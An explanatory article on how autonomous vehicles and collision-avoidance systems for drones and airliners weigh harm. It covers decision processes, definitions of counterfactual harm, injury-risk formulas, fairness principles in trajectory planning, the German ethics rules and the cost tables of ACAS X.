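# How autonomous vehicles and drones weigh the cost of harmful actions

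## How a learned system decides what a car or drone does next

An autonomous vehicle is a car or aircraft that travels without a person steering it. Sensors measure its surroundings, and software estimates what is nearby and what may happen next, then selects a manoeuvre, such as holding speed, braking, turning or climbing. Engineers call the decision-making part the agent, and the policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Programmers once wrote such rules by hand. In today's driverless cars, much of the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples or by trial and error.

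Almost any manoeuvre can hurt someone, and so can holding course. Braking hard for a plastic bag may cause a rear-end crash, but braking too late for a child is far worse. Any system that chooses between manoeuvres has to rank such outcomes, whether or not anyone wrote the ranking down.

### A car at a crossing

Suppose a driverless car nears a crossing without traffic lights while a cyclist approaches from the right. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 post by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes the steps that follow.

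The car has three kinds of sensor. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to map the scene in three dimensions. Cameras pick up signs and the colours of lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. A neural network combines their readings over time into a list of objects, such as cyclists, with the distance and speed of each. It also produces embeddings, long strings of numbers that keep detail the list leaves out. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, handles scenes that need interpretation. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle, where it is sensible to turn around or take another route even if the lanes beside it are clear.

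Both networks feed a third, the decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, or planned paths with timing. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same decoder producing both the predictions and the driving actions. At the crossing, then, one network produces both the prediction that the cyclist will ride on and the plan to slow down.

A separate component checks the plan before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this component compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. The cycle repeats with new sensor data many times before the car reaches the crossing. Nearly every part of this process uses learning, including the checking component, though the limits it enforces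 are fixed.

### A drone meeting another aircraft

A drone goes through similar stages, but much less of the process is learned. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the systems that take over in roughly the last minute before a possible mid-air collision.

The drone must first find the other aircraft. Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies to queries from other radios. The reply contains the altitude, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance. Direction is harder to measure, and the errors persist from one reading to the next. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite position. Gliders and ultralights may do neither, so a drone needs radar or cameras to detect them. Software then uses each new reading to update the other aircraft's estimated track. In ACAS Xu, the unmanned version of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance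 systems, the result is a set of possible situations, each weighted by how likely it is.

Most of the prediction happens before take-off. The designers assumed that the other aircraft would accelerate at random, with small changes more likely than large ones, and a computer used this assumption to calculate the expected cost of each available manoeuvre in each situation. In flight, the system looks up those costs, averages them over the possible situations, and selects the manoeuvre with the lowest average cost, such as a right turn at a given rate. If the other aircraft has a compatible system, one of the two chooses first and sends the other a restriction such as "do not turn left".

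A car or drone can choose its next action without a neural network. Researchers have tried using one to learn the policy for choosing actions, but Katz and colleagues call such techniques "often brittle" and say they need careful tuning before anyone can rely on them.

### Learning from recordings and learning from a score

Developers have two main ways to produce a learned policy. One is imitation learning, in which developers collect recorded driving situations together with what a good driver did in each. The computer then adjusts the network until it gives those responses a high probability. This procedure doesn't assign a number to harm. If the network brakes for cyclists, it does so because the recorded drivers did, and the data contains no examples of emergencies that none of those drivers met. Errors can also build up, since a small deviation takes the car to a position that no recording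 covers, where its next response is likely to be worse.

Reinforcement learning trains a system using scores instead of correct answers. The agent acts and receives a reward or penalty, and the computer shifts the policy towards actions that led to better total scores. The agent makes many mistakes during this process, so developers train it in simulation. Waymo trains its driving networks this way, using a second learned system, the Critic, to evaluate the result for unsafe or unlawful driving, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. The simulated traffic has to react to the car. As Waymo points out, other vehicles in a plain replay of recorded data don't respond to what the car does, so the agent cannot learn what its own braking causes.

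In practice, developers combine the methods. Waymo at first relied heavily on recordings of human drivers. Now the Critic also searches the fleet's driving for poor decisions, and the company generates better alternatives as new training examples.

Developers who use reinforcement learning have to decide how much uncomfortable braking to accept to prevent one collision, a decision they can avoid with imitation learning. Waymo's two posts name the factors in the score but give no figures for them.

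### The decision as arithmetic

Cars and drones face the same kind of mathematical problem, a Markov decision process (MDP), which models decisions made step by step. Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) write it with a few letters.

The state, s, describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a forecast. For a drone deciding whether to turn, Katz and colleagues list seven quantities: the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of both, the previous manoeuvre advised, and the time until the two aircraft are too close in height. An action, a, is something the agent can do. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. The policy, π, assigns an action to every state.

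A reward, r, is a number for how good a step is, and a cost, c, is a number for how bad it is, so a cost of 5 is a reward of −5. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later costs. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Expected cost is the average of the possible costs, each weighted by its probability. The agent tries to find the policy with the lowest expected total of discounted costs.

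Richard Bellman, an American mathematician, showed in the 1950s how to do this. Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost achievable from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The bracket holds the cost of acting now plus the expected cost of everything afterwards, on the assumption that the agent goes on to choose well. Since V appears on both sides, the practical method is to start at the end and work backwards.

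Take the cyclist again, with illustrative figures. A collision costs 1,000, a hard stop costs 10 and easing off early costs 2. The car makes two decisions, one second apart. At the first it can keep its speed or ease off. During the second that follows, the cyclist begins to stop with probability 0.9 or rides on with probability 0.1. The car can then keep going or brake hard. Leave the discount factor at 1 for now. The last decision comes first:

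| Situation at the second decision | Keep going | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist is stopping | 0 | 10 |
| Cyclist rides on, car at full speed | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 |
| Cyclist rides on, car already slower | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 10 |

The best choices cost 0, 60 and 10. One second earlier, keeping speed has no immediate cost and an expected cost of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 60 = 6. Easing off has an immediate cost of 2, which brings its expected cost to 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. The car should ease off, although nine times in ten easing off will turn out to have been unnecessary.

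That answer depends on the penalty assigned to a collision. If it is 100 instead of 1,000, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 1.5 and easing off still has one of 3, so the best policy keeps speed and accepts a collision in one of every 200 such approaches. Easing off becomes the better choice once the collision penalty exceeds 400. A low discount factor can also make the policy keep speed, and this is harder to notice. With the collision penalty back at 1,000 but γ below 0.4, the later danger counts for so little that keeping speed again has the lower expected penalty.

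A computer can solve a problem this way only if there are few enough states to go through one by one. Seven quantities with ten possible values each make ten million states, and each additional quantity multiplies that number by ten. A city street with thirty road users has far too many states, which is the main reason developers of driving systems use neural networks to approximate the policy or the values.

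### When the state is uncertain

The example assumed that the car could tell whether the cyclist was stopping, but a real car can't be certain of this from its sensors. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent has only a belief, a probability for each possible state, and it updates these probabilities with every sensor reading.

Suppose the car has eased off and its sensors detect no slowing by the cyclist. Before this reading, the chance that the cyclist was riding on was 0.1. The probability of this reading is 0.9 if the cyclist is riding on, and 0.3 if the cyclist is beginning to stop and the sensors miss it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the cyclist is riding on is now 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25.

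The car should brake, because keeping going has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 200 = 50, against 10 for braking. An agent that considered only the most likely state would assume the cyclist was stopping and keep going. With these penalties, the car should brake whenever the chance that the cyclist is riding on exceeds 5 percent. Many of its hard stops will therefore be needless (three out of four when that chance is 25 percent), and a designer who finds that intolerable has to raise the penalty for a hard stop, lower the penalty for a collision, or buy better sensors.

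This shortcut, solving the problem as if the state were known and then averaging the action costs over the belief, is called QMDP. Katz and colleagues report that ACAS X uses it because the averaging is quick enough to do in flight. QMDP assumes all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, so it places no value on gaining information, for example by edging forward to see past a parked van. A full POMDP solution does include that value, but takes much more computation.

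### What is in service

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. In October 2026 it operated about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter, compared with 558,000 in Tesla's best week. Tesla carries passengers without a safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026).

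The Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go runs fully driverless services in Shenzhen and Dubai. It had covered more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). The drone delivery company Zipline had passed 2.5 million deliveries by July (Popa, 2026, *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*). It is now asking the US aviation regulator to allow up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*).

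Companies differ in how much of the driving they leave to learned systems, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has the longest record to support that judgement, but it also has a commercial interest in it, since a higher standard is harder for newer rivals to meet. Baidu says it trains the Apollo Go fleet in a learned simulator, which can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

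### Where a designer can put harm

A designer who wants a machine like these to avoid hurting people can act at four points.

1. In the training score, a collision or a hard stop carries a penalty, as in the cyclist example. The penalty shapes the policy during training, and the finished network contains no separate number that anyone could look up or change.
2. During training, the designer can set a limit in place of a price, for instance at most one expected collision in ten million approaches, and have the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. The model for this is the constrained MDP.
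3. On the road or in the air, the software can generate several candidate manoeuvres, give each a cost and take the cheapest. The designer can then change the price of harm without retraining the network that proposes them.
4. After the choice, a safety filter can inspect the action and replace it if it looks unsafe, whatever the policy's own scoring favoured.

Real systems combine these methods. Waymo uses penalties in training and also checks the final trajectory. ACAS X includes a cost for collisions in a table computed in advance, and adds other costs in flight, for example to discourage descents close to the ground.

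## What counts as harm, and to whom

In the example of the cyclist at the crossing, a collision had a cost of 1,000 based only on how bad the outcome was, so the cost would have been the same if the cyclist had ridden into a stationary car. Aircraft designers already watch for this difference in cause by tracking the collisions that ACAS X's own advice induces. A car's designer has to decide whether a death that the car causes should have a higher cost than one it fails to prevent, how one injury compares with another, and how to add up risks to different people.

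### A bad outcome and a harmful action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent survive, so an agent that looks only at survival has no reason to prefer one to the other.

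Doctors do have a reason to prefer Treatment 1, since Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it and Treatment 1 never does. If the fatal reaction is unrelated to a patient's chance of recovering untreated, half of the people it kills would otherwise have survived.

| | Survive | Live, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 0% |
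| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The last column is the counterfactual harm. To define it in general, let a be the action taken, x the circumstances and y the outcome. Utility, U, is a number for how well off the person is. The definition also needs a default action, ā, for comparison, which here is giving no treatment. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* under ā | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

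where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. The probability takes account of what actually happened, so a patient's death after treatment 2 counts as evidence about that patient. The "max" drops the cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default. A mirror-image formula collects those cases as benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 30 percentage points for both treatments.

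Because only the difference matters to an agent that maximises expected utility, it will accept any amount of extra harm for the same amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract harm a second time:

V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 1 needs two units of benefit to justify one unit of harm. If survival is worth 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. Risk aversion would not have the same effect, because it also penalises bad luck that the agent did not cause.

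The penalty can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. The same paper applies it to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials, with a zero dose as the default. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the most effective dose, lowering the dose enough to lose 2 percent of the benefit removed 90 percent of the expected harm.

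Richens and colleagues prove that a designer can't, in general, get the same result with an ordinary reward that penalizes deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. Their theorem covers any reward that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the best-scoring policy does needless harm, even if the agent retrains after the change. Harm is "needless" if another action would do less harm and give at least as much expected utility. The collision penalties used so far are rewards of this kind, though the theorem doesn't show that a car will meet such a change on the road.

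Measuring harm against what would have happened otherwise is difficult because nobody observes that alternative. Recorded outcomes alone can't establish it, so the agent needs a causal model of its surroundings. For a car, a simulator could replay the same scene with a different manoeuvre, but the result would be reliable only if the simulated people behaved realistically.

### A car that swerves towards someone else

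Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car that is moving too fast to stop in time. If the car brakes in its lane, the pedestrian dies with probability 0.5. If it swerves onto the pavement, the pedestrian is safe but a bystander there dies with probability 0.4. These probabilities are illustrative. If each death counts as a harm of 1, a car that minimises expected harm will swerve, since 0.4 is less than 0.5.

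Richens and colleagues define harm for one person at a time, so the natural extension is to calculate it separately for the pedestrian and the bystander and add the results. If braking in lane is the default, swerving does an expected harm of 0.4 to the bystander, and braking does none to anyone. The total penalty is 0.5 for braking and 0.4 + 0.4λ for swerving, where λ is the weight on harm, so the car stays in its lane if λ is above 0.25.

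If the default is changed to swerving and the street stays the same, braking does an expected harm of 0.5 to the pedestrian and swerving harms nobody. The car then swerves at any level of harm aversion.

A doctor can usually compare a treatment with leaving the patient alone. A moving car has no equivalent default, since holding course may also kill the pedestrian. *Counterfactual harm* says in an appendix that it has no general method for choosing the default, and that the choice depends on what someone wants to know and on who owes what to whom. A doctor who withholds the standard treatment harms the patient because the doctor has a duty to give it, while a passer-by with no duty of care only fails to help. For cars, traffic law and ordinary driving practice could supply the default, which would probably be to brake in lane. Choosing a default is a decision about people's duties, even if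 the designer just accepts whatever the software happens to do first.

### Harm measured from a default level

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their account, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the person ends up with less than the default utility;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

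In one of their examples, a military drone finds two camps close together. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone cannot tell the camps apart. It bombs one to protect the refugees, but hits the refugees instead. The rebels would have killed the same people if the drone had held its fire, so a simple comparison with holding fire gives a harm of zero, even though it seems plain that the drone harmed the refugees.

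Beckers and colleagues get that answer from a more permissive test of causation, which allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the action changes. The rebels killed no one, because the bomb had already killed the refugees. If the bomb is removed and the rebels still kill no one, the refugees live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and if the default is being alive, it harmed them.

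Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting only the bomb's direct effect and not its effect on what the rebels do. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which causal paths to count gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the answer. *Counterfactual harm* replies that researchers make the same choice whenever they estimate the effect of a treatment, and that the modeller also has to choose a default utility.

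Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a driverless car comes upon a stationary car on a highway. It would hit that car within 8 seconds, but its passenger, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less than the collision would have. Suppose the utilities are 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for the collision. If doing nothing was the only alternative, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, since the alternative was worse. But Bob says he could have steered round the obstacle if the car had warned him. If that is true and warning him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The result under Richens and colleagues' approach also depends on the alternative, with zero harm compared with doing nothing and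 0.5 compared with a successful warning. The manufacturer decides which options the software has, so an investigator should not treat those options as the full list of alternatives.

In the swerving example, the two accounts can lead to opposite actions. Suppose the default for everyone is to be alive and unhurt. Braking then harms the pedestrian with probability 0.5, because swerving would have spared them, and swerving harms the bystander with probability 0.4. A car that minimises harm in Beckers and colleagues' sense therefore swerves, while a sufficiently harm-averse car that takes braking as its default action brakes. The accounts differ on whether the car harms the pedestrian by failing to rescue them at someone else's expense.

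Each side has counterexamples. Beckers and colleagues point out that if harm is measured against a default action, the default itself can never be harmful. Yet a doctor who follows the guidelines may give a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction, and the doctor has surely harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that calling an action the default only makes it a point of comparison and doesn't imply that it is right, so the way to find out what the drug did is to compare it with no drug.

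Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample to their own test. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank could swim out to help, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer stays put. The officer stays and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the test holds fixed the fact that the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue never fired, and with that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. The test therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Lowering the default utility would avoid this result, but it would also imply that the sharpshooter who fired did not harm him.

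Different definitions of harm give very different figures for the two medical treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes recovery as the default and compares each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 would have saved four in five of the 20 percent of patients who die after treatment 1, so treatment 1 harms 16 percent. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20 percent it kills. Richens and colleagues, whose figures are 0 and 10 percent, object that this method judges a drug against the best choice in hindsight, whereas clinical trials compare it with a placebo.

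Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, which would make neglect better than treatment 2. This follows if the rule only minimises harm. With the objective U − λh, however, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment is better only when λ is above 3.

A default action is the more practical baseline for a car choosing a manoeuvre in a fraction of a second, because the software makes only one comparison per option. Under the other account, the time needed to compute harm probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to involve only a few variables, which is plausible for an inquiry after a crash but much less so for software planning a manoeuvre in traffic.

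### From an impact to a number

In the discussion so far, every victim has either died or escaped unhurt. Real collisions can cause anything from a bruise to death, and a planner must estimate the severity of a possible crash as a number.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate it in two steps. The first is physics. When road users A and B collide, the sudden change in A's velocity is approximately

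Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,600 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits an 80 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's velocity changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The lighter party takes nearly all of the shock, even before allowing for the car's bodywork and airbags.

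The second step turns Δv into a probability of serious injury. Doctors grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment), and a person's MAIS is the grade of their worst injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to US crash records to estimate the chance of grade 3, "serious", or above:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. One curve applies to people inside vehicles and another to pedestrians and cyclists. With illustrative values of c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.4 per metre per second and c_area = 0, the pedestrian's H is 0.04 if the car travels at 18 km/h, 0.23 at 36 km/h and 0.67 at 54 km/h. A small difference in speed changes H most in the middle of the curve.

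The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, H. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out damage to property and deliberately avoid ranking death against a lifelong disability. As a result, their scale is coarse. A broken thigh bone and a death both count as "grade 3 or above", so the planner can distinguish them only by impact speed.

Economists put a value on the risk of death in money. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The "value of a statistical life" is then $10 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of death is valued at $10, which a designer can compare with the cost of a delay. Many people dislike putting a price on life, and the amount people will pay depends on their income. But a planner that adds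 risk and journey time together already trades one against the other at some rate.

### Adding up harm across people

The swerving example treated the pedestrian's risk and the bystander's as interchangeable. *Quantifying Harm* gives reasons to be careful about adding up risks this way. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as a policy that gives each of 100 people a 1 percent chance of that harm, yet many people find it much worse to single out a victim. They would also object more to a policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 if all the victims came from one poor minority.

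One response is to transform the probabilities before adding them. If each is squared, for instance, a certain victim still counts as 1, but 100 people who each face a 1% risk add up to only 0.01. The choice of transformation matters, because one that enlarges small probabilities makes the spread-out risk count for more than the certain harm.

Beckers and colleagues apply the idea to the speed of a driverless car. In their example, the chance of a fatal crash is one in a million if the car drives at the speed limit, and half that at 80 percent of the limit. Arriving promptly is worth 1, arriving late is worth 0.9, and dying is worth −1,000,000. Expected utility is then about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, so the car should slow down, but buyers prefer the faster car. A weight that rounds such small chances down to zero reproduces their preference, but it ignores the deaths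 at issue, some of which would be of people who never bought the car. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers have to consider how people ought to treat small risks as well as how they do.

They also propose naming in advance the groups that a policy must not burden unfairly. If the average harm in any of these groups exceeds the population average by more than a margin, β, the total harm increases by a fixed penalty, α. The penalty protects only the listed groups. Suppose the 1,000 victims make up the whole of one listed group. The average harm is then 1 in that group and 0.01 in the population, so the penalty applies. If the victims are instead chosen at random, the two averages are about equal and the penalty does not apply.

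Driverless cars could reduce total deaths while increasing the risk to some road users. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites the researcher Noah Goodall's example of driverless cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may reject such cars even though they save 900 lives on balance. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, even if the total risk falls.

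### A planner that shares out risk

A rule about categories of road user applies to a whole fleet over years, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues tried to build fairness into each manoeuvre. Their planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user nearby. It rejects any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, then picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum, the planner chooses among them by risk alone.

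The risk cost combines four principles. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist by passing close, or by passing wide and moving nearer to oncoming traffic. The risks below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupants | 1 | 4 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 8 | 3 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 1 | 4 |
| Average risk | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Average difference between two people's risks | 4.7 | 0.7 |
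| Worst injury that could happen (H) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The Bayes principle minimises the average risk, which favours passing close to the cyclist. The equality principle minimises the differences in risk between people, which favours passing wide. The maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the worst possible injury, however unlikely. It also favours passing close, because a head-on crash would be worse than hitting the cyclist. The planner uses a weighted sum of the three principles. If both manoeuvres exceed the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind the cyclist.

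The responsibility principle discounts the risk to people who helped to create the danger. It reduces a road user's share of the average by a fraction that is always less than 1, so everyone's safety still counts. The fraction depends on whether they broke a traffic rule, how heavy their vehicle is and how much room they had to avoid the crash. Who caused the danger therefore does affect the cost, but by lowering the protection given to a victim rather than raising the penalty for the car. Software can easily misjudge responsibility. As the paper acknowledges, a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless, or may be fleeing from an attacker.

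Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a planner that ignored risk altogether. They looked at the 100 highest risks that each planner created for each group. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, and exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car, because a collision injures them more. The injuries in simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern. The exception was total harm to people outside the car, which was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but there were too few crashes to say much about this result. The responsibility principle remains untested, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car and the researchers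 therefore switched the principle off.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that they can directly oppose one another, according to the summary in Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. The overtaking example shows such a conflict. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but that answer depends on the weights, and choosing them is a moral judgment. Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle equal weight for their test and left the final values, along with the maximum acceptable risk, to public agreement. Equal weights do not mean equal influence, because the worst possible injury can be close to 1, whereas a risk already includes the small probability of a collision. Geisslinger and colleagues raise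 the maximin term to a power to shrink it, and the choice of power matters as much as the choice of weight.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates everyone's risk from what its own car can see. A driver with the car in their blind spot may be far less certain where it is going. Their planner therefore estimates each risk twice, once from the car's position and once from the other person's, and minimises the average. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car's own risk was 7.5 to 8.7 percent higher than under a planner that considered only the car's view, and the risk to each other road user was 8.4 to 22.3 percent lower. A version that considered only other people's views did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car. These are changes in estimated risk, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. The other vehicles again followed fixed paths,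 so a surprised driver could not swerve or brake.

### Unavoidable crashes under the German rules

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published rules for automated driving. As Koopman and Widen summarise them, regulators should license an automated vehicle only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Risks that technology can't remove are acceptable on the same condition. The rules also put human life above animals and property, and make manufacturers, not passengers, responsible for the safety of the driving system.

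For unavoidable crashes, the commission prohibited software that decides which particular road users to harm, and it ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical condition. It allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. Under that last rule, the car should not swerve onto the pavement, even though swerving would reduce expected deaths from 0.5 to 0.4. A car that minimises an expected cost in which all deaths count equally would break the rule, while a car that brakes in lane by default, with a high enough λ, would follow it in this case.

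Geisslinger and colleagues' planner also ignores age and sex, and they see risk as a way to avoid explicit choices between lives. That works while the probability of a crash is small. As a crash becomes certain, the planner still takes the trajectory with the lowest cost, and that choice determines which person is harmed.

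## Putting a price on a collision: the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X

The designers of ACAS X published the numerical costs they assigned to a collision and to the warnings meant to prevent one. They used a computer to find the policy with the lowest total expected cost, as in the cyclist example. The work began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The version for airliners advises pilots to climb or descend. Its designers had to weigh the risk of a collision against the disruption that a needless manoeuvre causes to the crew and air traffic control.

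### The rules that came before

Before ACAS X, airliners carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). In 1978 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego, killing 144 people. After another collision killed 82 people at Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required large aircraft to carry TCAS, which is now compulsory on them worldwide.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS works. TCAS projects the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilot about vertical speed. It compares a standard climb with a standard descent, each starting five seconds later to allow for the pilot's reaction, and chooses the direction that leaves more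 room between the aircraft. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives the required separation.

TCAS has many further rules for dealing with noisy sensors, slow pilots and changes of advice. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that they had come to include "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". TCAS also trades collisions against false alarms, but it does so through dozens of thresholds rather than a single number.

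The rules can fail when people do something the designers did not expect. In 2002, TCAS advised one crew over Überlingen, Germany, to climb and another to descend. The first crew descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed, and the two aircraft collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules at the time did not allow it. Engineers later fixed that case. The next version of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

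TCAS was still hard to improve on. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and both crews follow its advice.

### Five prices

An early version of the new logic appears in Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. It covers two aircraft that approach each other head-on, and it uses these costs:

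| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision (NMAC) | 1 |
| Alert (a first advisory to climb or descend) | 0.01 |
| Strengthening the advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing the advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

In an NMAC, two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Strengthening an advisory means increasing the climb or descent rate it specifies. The negative cost in the last row is a small reward, which makes the system more likely to end an advisory once the danger has passed.

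Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say that the costs were "chosen somewhat arbitrarily". They wanted an alert to cost little compared with an NMAC, and a strengthening to cost less than a reversal because it is a less severe manoeuvre. Only the ratios affect the policy, since multiplying every cost by 1,000 would leave the best action in each situation unchanged. An NMAC here costs 100 times as much as an alert, the same ratio as between the collision and the hard stop in the cyclist example.

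It's easy to work out what that ratio implies. Let p₀ be the probability of an NMAC if the system never alerts, and p₁ the probability if it alerts now. Ignoring the smaller terms, staying silent has an expected cost of p₀ and alerting has an expected cost of 0.01 + p₁. An alert is therefore worth issuing only if

p₀ − p₁ > 0.01

At the margin, the system will issue 100 alerts to prevent one NMAC. Katz and colleagues put the chance that an NMAC ends in a collision at below one in ten, so this amounts to at least 1,000 alerts for each collision prevented.

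The system can also wait a second and decide again, which makes the condition for alerting now stricter. Suppose that waiting leads to an alert later with probability q and to an NMAC with probability p_w. Waiting then costs p_w + 0.01q, and alerting now is better only if

p_w − p₁ > 0.01 × (1 − q)

If an alert is 90 percent likely to come anyway, an extra risk of 0.001 from waiting is enough to justify alerting at once. If it is only 40 percent likely, the extra risk has to exceed 0.006.

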